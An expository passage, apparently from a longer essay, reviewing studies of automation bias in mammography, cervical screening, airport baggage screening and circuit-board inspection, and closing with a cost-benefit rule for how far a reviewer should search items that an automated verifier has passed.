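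Another possible explanation is the scores. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the software placed three marks on a healthy woman's films, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked these films for recall when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The readers may have taken a score of 35% to mean the region was probably harmless. If so, a low score can reassure a reader much as a missing mark does.

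Cameras recorded where the readers looked. On the cancers that the AI missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it. That is a drop of about 6%, while detection fell by nearly half, so a lower rate of fixations can hardly account for all the missed cancers. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that correct marks did not change how the readers' eyes moved. Hall also notes that the researchers acknowledged limitations, including that they tested one vendor's software and that the readers had little experience of working with AI. Readers who use the same product every day might learn to rely less on the absence of a mark, or might come to trust it more.

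In the eye-tracking study *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI support, while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. Looking less at the rest saves effort when the software has marked the right place, but it risks missing a cancer elsewhere.

Wrong advice can do at least as much damage as a missing mark. Dratsch and colleagues (2023; appraised in Sánchez 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*) told 27 radiologists that an AI system had graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion, though no such system existed. The researchers made the first ten grades correct to build trust, then gave a wrong grade for 12 of the remaining 40. Inexperienced readers chose the correct grade for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when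 it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Readers who followed the wrong grades made commission errors, because they acted on a stated opinion. Unlike the comparison in Taib and colleagues, the gap between right and wrong suggestions includes the help that readers got from the right ones, so it overstates the harm compared with working alone.

### Abnormal cells that the machine showed and the reader missed

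An aid can lead to missed disease even when it points to the right place. *MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared two ways of reading cervical smear samples in Greater Manchester. In manual reading, a cytoscreener (someone trained to spot abnormal cells) scans the whole slide under a microscope. In automation-assisted reading, a machine first scans the slide and selects the fields of view that look abnormal, and an automated microscope shows these to the cytoscreener.

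The trial randomly assigned 48,271 of its 72,837 women to a group whose slides staff read both manually and with automation assistance. Staff based each woman's care on the worse of the two results. If both readings were normal, she had no further investigation, so the trial could only compare the readings with each other. For every 100 cases of precancerous change at grade II or worse that manual reading detected, automation-assisted reading detected about 92, with a 95% confidence interval of 85 to 95.

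Kitchener and colleagues attribute most of the missed cases to readers failing to detect abnormalities in the fields that the machine had presented, rather than to the machine's choice of fields, even though the reader no longer scans the whole slide. The readers did not recognise the abnormal cells or did not judge them abnormal. In the joint-failure model described earlier, these are errors that the machine flagged and the reader missed.

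This suggests that the machine's selection was not the only cause of the misses. Perfect selection would have prevented only the minority of misses in which the machine never showed the reader the abnormal cells. One of the two systems in the trial also classified 22% of slides as needing no human review. Those slides contained only 3.1% of the disease that the trial detected, so they were a fairly small source of loss for that system.

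The result does not prove that automation made the cytoscreeners careless. People who read slides by hand also overlook cells in plain view, and each method found some abnormalities that the other missed. Someone who scans a whole slide may come across many abnormal cells, and so has more chances to notice one than someone who sees only a selection. Speed may also have mattered, since cytoscreeners could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machine. They generally found the work more monotonous with it. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against automation-assisted reading because of these results, although they judged the sorting function very reliable.

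Readers in breast screening sometimes consider a correct flag and reject it. In the NHS, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third settles disagreements through arbitration. Researchers tested what happened when Google's AI replaced the second reader. The Croatian news site tportal, in *AI otkriva više slučajeva raka dojke od liječnika, no postoji kvaka*, reports that doctors at arbitration overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had correctly identified a cancer, often because they were unsure how it had reached its conclusion. These doctors relied on the AI too little. Urging them to trust it more might recover some of those 93 cancers, but it could also make them more likely to take the absence of a flag as a sign that there is no cancer.

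### What screening trials can and cannot detect

All the mammography experiments above used a far higher proportion of cancers, and of failures by the tool, than readers meet at work, so their overall sensitivity figures are useless as forecasts. About 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have breast cancer, according to the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He adds that readers miss a larger share of cancers as cancer becomes rarer. The experiments also leave uncertain how much less often readers in a real clinic would detect a cancer when the tool fails to mark it. The effect could be larger or smaller than in the experiments. If the software seldom fails, readers have better grounds to trust it and may be less prepared when it does.

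The largest randomised evidence on how the gains and losses balance out in real screening programmes comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that compared AI-supported reading with standard reading by two people. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* explains that software assigned about 90% of examinations in the AI group to a single reader, who also had its support. Sánchez reports that readers detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a ratio of 1.29 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and that their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

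HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) summarises the trial's final analysis, which counted interval cancers. This count is a suitable test for the harm that Taib and colleagues found. If readers were missing many cancers because the AI had not marked them, some of those cancers should surface before the next screening round, and doctors would find them without the AI's help. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. A large increase in interval cancers is therefore unlikely, but the trial could not rule out a rise of up to 18%.

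Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both cases. Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers readers detected at screening, about 1.4 per 1,000 women. The interval cancer rate was only 0.2 per 1,000 lower with AI. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused illness, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

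A screening programme can benefit from AI even if readers miss more of the cancers that the AI leaves unmarked. Suppose the software fails to mark 10% of cancers and readers' sensitivity on those falls by the full 32 points that Taib and colleagues measured. Overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, which a gain of 3.6 points on the other 90% would offset. In Taib and colleagues' test set, where the software missed 35% of cancers, the gain on the others would have to be 17 points.

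When readers use the software, women whose cancers it marks are more likely to be diagnosed early than if the same readers had worked without it, and women whose cancers it misses are less likely to be. MASAI cannot show whether this happened, because its groups also differed in the number of readers. Two people read each film in the standard group, while one person read most films in the AI group. To measure the effect of missing marks, researchers would also have to run the software on the standard group's films without showing readers its output.

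Results from routine practice are consistent with MASAI's. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women that compared examinations at 12 sites using the software. Readers detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about the same. The study did not assign women at random, so differences between the groups may have contributed to the gain. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after the introduction of AI, and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out the effects of other changes in the programme.

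Even good software leaves many cancers for readers to find. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS screening services and followed the women for 39 months. The AI was more sensitive than the first human reader, at 54.1% against 43.7%. It flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which the original screening had not caught. It did not flag the other 75%, some of which may not have been visible when the women were screened. When the researchers installed the system at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold, which changes which cancers it marks, because the images differed too much from the earlier ones.

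## What inspectors miss among errors the aid was never built to find

The mammography experiments concern errors that the aid was built to detect but missed. Experiments with airport screeners can test whether people find items the aid was not built to detect, because screeners who use an explosives detector also have to find guns and knives.

A detector's false alarm could harm the search for a knife by drawing the screener's attention away from it. The absence of an alarm could also harm the search, because it may reassure the screener about the whole bag. This second situation is much more common. If a detector with a false alarm rate of 6% to 20% treats bags containing knives like other bags, it leaves 80 to 94 of every 100 unmarked.

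### A mark on the wrong object

Huegli and colleagues tested the effect of misplaced marks on 112 professional screeners from one international airport. They excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates and six who did not finish, leaving 99. Each screener inspected 534 X-ray images of cabin bags, with 15 seconds for each. Of these bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife, and no bag contained more than one of them. To reject a bag, the screener first had to click on the suspicious object.

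All the screeners worked with a simulated detector that put a red frame around possible explosives. It framed 48 of the 64 bombs, a hit rate of 75%, and harmless objects in 32 other bags. The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups, which differed only in where those 32 false frames appeared.

| Group | False marks in gun bags | False marks in knife bags | False marks in bags with nothing prohibited |
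|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Miscues only | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Mixed | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The researchers told the screeners the detector's hit rate and false alarm rate. They also warned that a frame could be wrong while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag, but did not say how often this would happen. The screeners practised on 66 images with feedback and then did the main test without it.

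Screeners in the false-alarms-only group found more knives than those in the miscues-only group (p = 0.04) or the mixed group (p = 0.02), after correction for multiple comparisons. Huegli and colleagues put the difference at about 8 percent. If they mean percentage points, a screener whose detector made miscues missed two or three more of the 32 knives. The mixed group also found fewer guns than the false-alarms-only group (p = 0.02), but the miscues-only group did not.

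The groups found 93%, 92% and 90% of the bombs. They did not differ significantly in this rate, in response time, or in how highly the screeners rated their trust in the detector. An airport that monitored only bomb detection, speed and staff opinion would therefore have seen no sign of the missed knives.

The paper also reports effect sizes as partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to one factor with the variation that no factor explains:

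partial eta squared = variation due to the factor ÷ (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

It counts 0.01 as small, 0.06 as medium and 0.14 as large. For guns and knives together, the reported value is 0.05 for the difference between groups, and 0.04 for the interaction, which tests whether that difference depends on the kind of target. Readers can check these values, because partial eta squared also follows from the F statistic and its two degrees of freedom:

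partial eta squared = F × df1 ÷ (F × df1 + df2)

For the difference between groups, F is 4.82 with 2 and 95 degrees of freedom, which gives an effect size of 0.09. For the interaction, F is 4.10, which gives 0.08. Both effects are medium on the paper's own scale, although its discussion describes many of the effects on performance as small. The published values may be generalised eta squared, a related measure that is usually lower in a design like this one. The choice of measure does not change the difference of 8 points.

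### Which knives the screeners missed

The published hit rates can't directly test the obvious explanation, that a misplaced mark distracts the screener from the knife in the same bag, because they combine knife bags with and without a mark. In the miscues-only group, half of the knife bags had one. If the whole loss fell on those bags, a misplaced mark cut the chance of finding the knife by about 16 percentage points. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife bags had a mark, yet the screeners found no more knives than the miscues-only group, so each mark would have had to reduce the chance by about twice as much.

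Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the miscues-only group adapted. Every wrong frame in that group was in a bag with a gun or knife, so a screener who had dismissed a frame could infer that there was something else to find. In the mixed group, only half of the wrong frames were in such bags. At a real checkpoint almost none would be, because very few bags contain a weapon. If this explanation is right, the miscues-only results understate how much wrong frames would harm screeners' performance at work.

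Chance could also have produced this pattern. Each group had only about 33 people. The mixed group also had the lowest average for bombs, though not significantly, so its members may have been slightly weaker screeners. The researchers could have checked this by first testing each group without the detector.

Some of the missed knives may have been in bags without a mark. When the researchers moved false marks into gun and knife bags, they left fewer guns and knives in unmarked bags. Each group saw 454 unmarked bags, of which 14% contained a gun or knife in the false-alarms-only group, 11% in the mixed group and 7% in the miscues-only group. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, so screeners in the last two groups may have searched unmarked bags less thoroughly. But they had little chance to learn how rare targets were in those bags, since the practice images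 included only four guns and four knives.

The existing data could help separate these explanations. Sixteen knife bags had a false mark in the miscues-only group and no mark in the false-alarms-only group. If marks distract screeners from what else is in the bag, most of the extra misses should be in those 16 bags. If screeners were searching unmarked bags less thoroughly, there should be extra misses in the other 16 too.

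The experiment also counted a knife as missed when the screener rejected the bag but clicked on the framed object instead of the knife. At an airport, that bag would go to a second search. Staff who opened it might find the knife, but a test for traces of explosives would not reveal it. Screeners recognised most miscues, but the whole difference of 8 points would be explained if those in the miscues-only group had wrongly accepted only one in six of the frames in knife bags and would otherwise have found those knives.

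Earlier experiments support the idea that a misplaced mark can distract people, but they tested it on targets the aid was built to find. Huegli and colleagues describe one by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan, in which students searched greyscale X-ray images for knives with an aid meant to find knives. When the aid marked the wrong place, the students missed most of the knives. They had reason to treat the mark as the answer, because it was supposed to show a knife. The airport screeners knew that a red frame meant explosives and was unrelated to knives. Their detection fell less, which is consistent with that difference, but they were also professionals and had colour images, which make prohibited articles easier to find.

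Suppose a misplaced mark at a checkpoint lowers the chance of finding a knife by 16 to 32 percentage points, as it would if the whole loss in the two groups fell on marked bags. With a false alarm rate of 6% to 20%, screeners would then miss roughly one to six more of every 100 knives. At a rate of 5%, which newer detectors based on computed tomography may achieve, they would miss roughly one or two more. These figures apply only where screeners resolve the marks on screen themselves. Huegli and colleagues expect each miscue to do more harm in real work, because 24% of the bags in their experiment contained a prohibited article, compared with about 2% to 4% at airports, where most of these are test images and covert tests.

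The experiment is fairly good evidence that miscues can make screeners worse at finding a category of item the detector cannot detect, because the participants were professionals and were randomly assigned to groups. It is weaker evidence about how the harm arises or how large it is. It also cannot show whether a silent detector makes screeners miss knives, because it had no group without a detector to compare with the false-alarms-only group, whose detector never marked a gun or knife.

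### Guns and knives that the detector never marks

An earlier experiment includes the missing comparison. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98. They wanted to know whether passengers could leave laptops and other electronic devices in their bags, so they hid every bomb, gun and knife inside such a device. Each screener inspected 384 images, including 16 with a bomb, 16 with a gun and 16 with a knife.

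The researchers randomly assigned the screeners to three groups. One inspected devices in separate trays without a detector, one inspected devices in separate trays with a detector, and one used the same detector but inspected devices left inside bags. The detector framed 12 of the 16 bombs and made 34 false alarms. It never framed anything in an image with a gun or knife, so comparing the two groups that inspected trays directly tests how having a detector affects screeners' ability to find threats it wasn't built to detect.

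The detector did not affect how many guns and knives the screeners found. Huegli and colleagues had predicted this, and they take it as a sign that a detector does not impair attention to other prohibited articles. Response times are consistent with this, because screeners did not inspect trays faster with the detector. If they had only glanced at unmarked trays, they would probably have finished sooner.

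The result is stronger evidence against a large loss than against a small one. Suppose screeners find about 80% of the knives and differ from one another only by chance. With about 33 screeners per group and 16 knives per screener, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 5 percentage points, so a loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

The guns and knives were also fairly easy to find. A knife fits into a laptop only in the battery compartment, so screeners saw it from a limited range of angles. In the later experiment on miscues, the harm was clearer for knives than for guns, which are easier to recognise. If the aid's silence also harms mainly the search for difficult targets, the earlier experiment was unlikely to detect an effect. The screeners also had good reason to keep looking for weapons, since guns and knives made up two-thirds of the prohibited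 articles.

The equal hit rates are harder to interpret because screeners with the detector rejected trays more readily. They wrongly rejected nearly twice as many sound trays as screeners without it. False marks were not the main reason, since screeners with the detector rejected about four of the 34 falsely marked trays (13%) and about 27 of the 302 unmarked sound ones (9%). The lack of a mark evidently did not make them more willing to accept a tray.

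That is some evidence against a general loss of vigilance, but it does not rule out a small one. The experiment counted any rejection of a tray with a knife as a hit, whatever had made the screener suspicious, so people who reject more trays should catch a few more knives by accident. If they catch only as many as before, they may have become slightly worse at recognising knives. Or the extra suspicion may have concerned only explosives, leaving the search for knives unchanged.

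The detector did not help screeners find guns and knives either. One argument for automating part of a task is that people can give the rest more attention, so a screener who leaves bombs to the detector could, in principle, search more carefully for knives. Neither this experiment nor the flight-monitoring experiment with students found such a benefit.

Two other experiments by overlapping teams do little to settle the question. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared screening with and without a detector at two international airports. Its abstract gives results for bombs and bare explosives but not for guns or knives. In 2020, Huegli and two colleagues tested 122 screeners with three versions of a detector. According to the summary in CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), these screeners found guns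 easily and knives less easily, and well-trained screeners without a detector had shown similar results in earlier studies. That comparison would not reveal a modest spill-over, because the people and images differed from study to study.

The direct evidence on the aid's silence therefore comes from one randomised comparison, which found no effect. To look for a smaller effect, researchers would need to repeat it with more knives, hide them where unaided screeners often miss them, and make weapons much rarer. Some independence would also help, since Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, co-authored all four of these experiments.

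### Bombs that the detector should have marked

In the same 2022 experiment, the detector also failed to frame four of the 16 bombs. Screeners who inspected trays missed 60% of those four, and screeners who inspected bags missed 82%. Huegli and colleagues conclude that screeners missed most unmarked bombs because they relied too much on the detector. If so, the lack of a frame hurt detection of bombs much more than detection of items the detector was not built to find, such as knives. People might well behave this way, since a missing frame is evidence only about bombs.

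However, the figures for trays make such a large effect unlikely. Combining them shows how many of the 16 bombs the average screener missed.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs missed, out of 12 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Unmarked bombs missed, out of 4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| All bombs missed, out of 16 | 7.4 | 9.8 |

Screeners who used the detector missed an average of 7.4 of the 16 bombs, or about 46%. The group without a detector found significantly fewer bombs, so it must have missed more than 46%. Screeners with the detector missed 60% of the four bombs it didn't mark. If those four were about as hard to find as the others, the lack of a mark raised the miss rate on them by less than 14 points, if at all. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to know how often the unaided group missed those four bombs.

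No such estimate is possible for devices inside bags, because no group inspected them without a detector. Screeners distinguished unmarked bombs from unmarked sound items about equally well in bags and in trays, but they were less willing to reject bags. Without a mark, they rejected 18% of bags with a bomb and 3% of sound bags, compared with 40% and 9% for trays. In both cases, the odds of rejecting an item with a bomb were about seven times the odds of rejecting a sound one. The 82% miss rate for bags is therefore not clear evidence that screeners relied on the detector more heavily when the task became harder.

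About two-thirds of the bombs that screeners missed had a red frame around the explosive. The cervical screening trial had a similar result. An airport that worried only about screeners trusting the detector when it marked nothing would overlook most of the missed bombs. Screeners dismissed 42% of correct marks on trays and 54% on bags, and in both groups they found fewer bombs than the detector alone had marked.

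Screeners do much better with unmarked bombs when they can recognise the parts. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and an explosive charge, usually with wires between them, and screeners are trained to look for these. An electronic device conceals them among its own components. The bombs in the 2025 experiment on miscues were not hidden this way. Given their overall hit rates, screeners in every group must have found at least 60% of the 16 unmarked bombs even if they accepted all 48 correct marks, and more if they dismissed any.

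The 2020 experiment gives a similar result with a much less sensitive detector. CASRA reports that screeners found between 79% and 88% of bombs, depending on the version of the detector, although one version marked only 21% of explosives. If that share also held for bombs, screeners using this version must have found at least 73% of the bombs it left unmarked. But bare explosives often look like a harmless organic mass, and screeners dismissed about half of the detector's correct marks on them when it marked 86% of targets and also 20% of bags without one.

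Hättenschwiler and colleagues found that experienced screeners detected bombs well without any aid, and that a detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners with less than a year in the job got substantially better at detecting both bombs and bare explosives with the detector. Newcomers gain the most from a correct mark because they find fewer bombs on their own, which also makes them less able to catch a bomb the detector has missed. Nearly half of the screeners in the 2022 experiment had worked for less than a year, so their low detection of unmarked bombs may be partly due to inexperience as well as to the hiding places.

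## Why people search less after an automated check

Readers in the mammography experiments found fewer of the cancers that the software had left unmarked. Airport screeners, by contrast, found as many guns and knives with an explosives detector that raised no alarm as they did without one. An explanation of over-reliance has to fit both results. Researchers have proposed several, and more than one may be right. The table shows what each implies for errors in a blind category, though little of this research was designed to test that.

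| Explanation | What the reviewer does | Expected effect on errors in a blind category |
|---|---|---|
| Marks draw the eye | Looks at marked areas and skips others | Loss in items that carry a mark elsewhere |
| Search stops sooner | Finishes early | Loss if one search serves for every kind of error |
| Signs get explained away | Notices something, then decides it is harmless | Little loss if the reviewer knows the scope |
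| Errors become rarer | Gives up sooner or demands clearer evidence | Depends on whether people track rarity by kind |
| Responsibility feels shared | Tries less hard | Loss wherever the reviewer thinks the verifier is also looking |
| Scope is misunderstood | Treats a pass as covering everything | Large loss, which correct information would remove |

### Where people look and when they stop

Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere*, tracked the eyes of 47 untrained people as they searched for targets hidden in a cloudy, grainy texture. For some of them, a simulated detection tool marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors. In the first experiment, the marks showed where a target might be. People with the tool found more targets overall but missed more of the unmarked ones than people without it. In the second experiment,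 the marks gave information about what an object was. People with the tool did not find more targets overall, nor did they miss significantly more of the unmarked ones. In both experiments, people with the tool looked at a smaller share of the image.

The marks narrowed the search, but the narrower search led to clearly more misses in only one of the two experiments. Looking at less of the image therefore does not by itself explain the harm, although the second experiment may have been too small to detect a modest increase in misses.

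A mark could also end the search early by making people feel they have dealt with the image. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) gave people a difficult search in which a red circle sometimes highlighted an object. When the circle was usually right, people missed more targets when it highlighted the wrong object, and they were quicker to say there was no target. When the circle was often wrong, neither effect appeared. A conspicuous mark therefore cut the search short only when people had some reason to believe it.

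This result suggests that each miscue may do less harm at airports, where nearly every mark is a false alarm and screeners should have little reason to stop searching when they see one. Yet Huegli and colleagues expect each miscue to do more harm at airports than in their experiment. No experiment with professional screeners has yet compared the two predictions.

If visible marks cause the trouble, a tool that shows nothing until the reader asks about a particular spot should avoid it. Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, tested such an interactive tool in an artificial task modelled on mammography. They found no drop in detection of unmarked targets with this tool, but they did find one with ordinary marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that the researchers compared each kind of tool with unaided search, but never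 directly with the other.

Narrowed or shortened search does not explain the older mammography studies well. Readers in the ImageChecker trial were told to look at the films before the marks, and marks seen after a search cannot direct it. Readers may have searched less carefully at first because they knew the marks were coming, as they would if they treated the tool as a safety net. In more recent work, though, Taib and colleagues found that readers' fixation rate barely changed while their detection of unmarked cancers fell by nearly half.

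### Signs that the reviewer sees and dismisses

A reader can search the whole image and still dismiss a faint shadow because the tool didn't mark it. The reader is treating the missing mark as a second opinion. If the tool is designed to detect that kind of error, the missing mark is real but weak evidence.

If this happens often, readers who use a tool should detect fewer doubtful signs but about as many obvious ones, and they should also recall fewer healthy women. Both patterns appear in the comparison by Alberdi and colleagues, although they could also mean that the aided readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. The explanation also fits the airport result, because screeners who know what an explosives detector detects have no reason to think a blade-shaped outline is harmless when the alarm doesn't sound.

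People can also look at an error and take in very little. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch in which people working with an automated assistant called up the information that would have exposed its mistake, but still missed it. Afterwards they did not know what that information had been. In another study, pilots looked at the display showing the autopilot's mode but did not notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

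In both kinds of miss the reviewer's eyes reach the error, so a coarse record of eye movements looks the same for both. A reviewer who noticed a shadow but explained it away should remember it afterwards, and could write it down before seeing the verifier's output, whereas a reviewer who took nothing in would have nothing to report.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images made to resemble X-rayed bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

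Earlier research on vigilance had shown that people overlook rare signals, but those signals were brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that a mammogram or an X-ray of a bag stays on the screen until the person chooses to move on, so searchers who miss a rare target had the opportunity to find it.

Errors are rarer among the items a verifier passes. In the batch of 10,000 items described earlier, 1.2% of all items have an error of any kind, compared with 0.25% of those that pass. A reviewer who works mainly on passed items therefore sees far fewer errors, and may come to miss a larger share of them even without particularly trusting the verifier. The same would happen if a careful colleague had removed the errors.

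Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may give up sooner, but they may also look directly at a rare target without recognising it. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* attributes this failure to a stricter standard of evidence, which leads people to recognise only the most striking or typical examples. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also favours the threshold for noticing over the threshold for quitting, at least in searches where the display changes. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public with targets in either 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, asking reviewers to spend longer on each image may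 achieve little.

Only the errors that the verifier can detect become rarer after a pass. If people respond to how often they find any error, the verifier will make them worse at finding both those errors and the ones it cannot detect. If they respond to each kind separately, this effect should not make them worse at finding the errors it cannot detect.

The experiments in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* hint at the second possibility. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, and one of them, adding common targets of another kind, did not help. A verifier removes common targets, so perhaps this does little harm to the search for rare ones. The inference is loose, since people might lose vigilance more easily than they gain it.

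Experiments on how rarity affects people searching with an aid have produced conflicting results. Drew and colleagues (2020) found that ordinary marks made people miss more unmarked targets when targets were rare than when they were common. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) used mammograms and found that wrong cues led people to miss more cancers. But when people with an aid searched for a range of masses, rarity had no effect. Over-reliance is therefore hard to explain by rarity alone, because wrong cues led people to miss more cancers even where rare cancers were no harder to find than common ones.

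### When a robot has already checked the part

People often put less effort into a task when they share it than when they do it alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Cymek and Manzey found it in pairs of people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone.

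Cymek and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens when the first inspector is a robot. They asked 42 students to look for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards, which took about 90 minutes. Twenty students saw red marks that a robotic arm called Panda had supposedly placed after inspecting each board. The other 22 saw no marks and believed that Panda was inspecting different boards. Panda inspected nothing, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the computer could record which parts of each board a student had uncovered.

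The robot, Panda, correctly marked all 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session. In the last quarter it left five of the 24 defects unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working with Panda found 3.3. The reported p value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, which the researchers could justify because they had predicted the direction. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.06. Results also varied more among the students working with Panda, so a few of them may account for much of the gap.

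The two groups did not differ significantly in how long they searched or how much of each board they uncovered. Those tests left out the last quarter, where the misses occurred, but the averages there were also close. The group with the robot missed 34% of the unmarked defects, but both groups uncovered about 90% of the area, so skipped areas are unlikely to explain that miss rate. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students kept moving the mouse out of routine but paid less attention to what it revealed.

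The evidence here that responsibility feels shared is weak, because students in both groups agreed to a similar extent that they felt responsible for the task. A single question at the end of the session may have missed a difference, and students who know that researchers will analyse their work may be reluctant to admit to slacking. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* reported that people tended to cede responsibility to a software assistant, so the feeling may depend on the task.

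Trust in an accurate machine and social loafing would produce the same misses. To tell them apart, researchers could show everyone identical marks but tell some participants that a person placed them, others that a robot did, and others that they came from a colleague who would not share the blame. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* used part of this design, with scripted marks that participants attributed to a very reliable human inspector. It notes that earlier studies found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that a poor partner can make people try harder. But to compensate for a partner's weaknesses, a reviewer has to know what they are.

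All five of Panda's misses were in-scope, since it had correctly marked other defects of the same types. A small change to the experiment would test a blind category. The researchers could have Panda mark every crack and scratch but no soldering faults, and tell half of the students this in advance.

That change would also test the simplest explanation, that reviewers do not know what the verifier checks. A person who thinks an explosives detector also finds knives has a good reason to search less carefully for knives. The screeners in the airport experiments knew what the detector covered, which may be why they did not perform measurably worse when it gave no alarm. But this knowledge did not fully protect them from miscues, so correct information would solve only part of the problem. How large a part is unknown, because none of the experiments described here varied what people knew about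 the verifier's scope.

### An account based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the most widely cited attempt to bring these findings together, reviewed two bodies of research that had developed separately. Studies of complacency mostly concerned operators who monitored automation while doing something else by hand. Studies of automation bias concerned people who took advice from a decision aid, and treated the bias as a mental shortcut. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues kept the distinction in a later paper, *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, which connects bias with wrong advice and complacency with missing advice.

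Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. In their model, a person's attitudes and the apparent reliability of the automation create a tendency towards complacency. Competing tasks and the person's current state, such as tiredness, determine whether that tendency affects their behaviour. If it does, the person consults less of the underlying information or takes in less of what they consult. When the automation is right, nothing goes wrong, and the person learns that checking less is safe. When it is wrong, the same lapse can lead them to miss a problem it didn't flag (an omission error) or follow its incorrect advice (a commission error).

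The feedback loop explains why over-reliance can grow over months of uneventful work. Noticing a failure reduces trust, but people notice only some failures. If the automated check cannot detect a type of error, nothing interrupts the loop unless somebody else finds the errors. A baggage screener who misses a knife, for example, receives the same feedback as one who inspected a bag without a knife.

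The model fits the flight-monitoring experiment well, since the students there also had a joystick task, but it fits single-task work less well. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with monitoring for the operator's attention, but Cymek's students only inspected circuit boards. If looking for three kinds of defect counted as a set of competing tasks, the condition would rule out very little.

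### When checking less is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to call operators complacent. Even a perfect monitor, who looks at each instrument exactly as often as its failure rate warrants, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when something fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove that the operator was complacent. Researchers would have to show that the operator looked less often than a perfect monitor would. Joachim Meyer's 2001 work on warnings raises the related point that how far someone should rely on the absence of a warning depends on how often the system misses problems and how much harm a miss does.

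The standard they call for can be written as a rule. A reviewer should go on searching for an error as long as

chance that the error is there × chance of finding it × cost of missing it > cost of looking

Suppose the reviewer's time costs £1 a minute, and a one-minute search of the 10,000-item batch for either kind of error finds 80% of the errors of that kind. Each missed error costs £200 if it is an A error, which the verifier can detect, and £2,000 if it is a B error, which it cannot.

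| | Value of searching an unchecked item | Value of searching a passed item |
|---|---|---|
| Search for A errors | £1.60 | £0.08 |
| Search for B errors | £3.20 | £3.23 |

Before the check, searching for A errors and searching for B errors are each worth a minute. After a pass, the search for A errors, which the verifier can detect, is worth 8p, so the reviewer should drop it. The search for B errors is worth as much as before because the verifier cannot detect them.

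The best use of the spare minute depends on whether the reviewer can move on to another item. A second search for B errors would be worth about 40p if it found half of those the first search missed. That is less than the minute costs, so a reviewer who can move on should do so. If the time for each item is fixed, the reviewer should spend the minute on the second search for B errors, which is worth five times as much as the search for A errors. The first search for B errors should not get shorter in either case.

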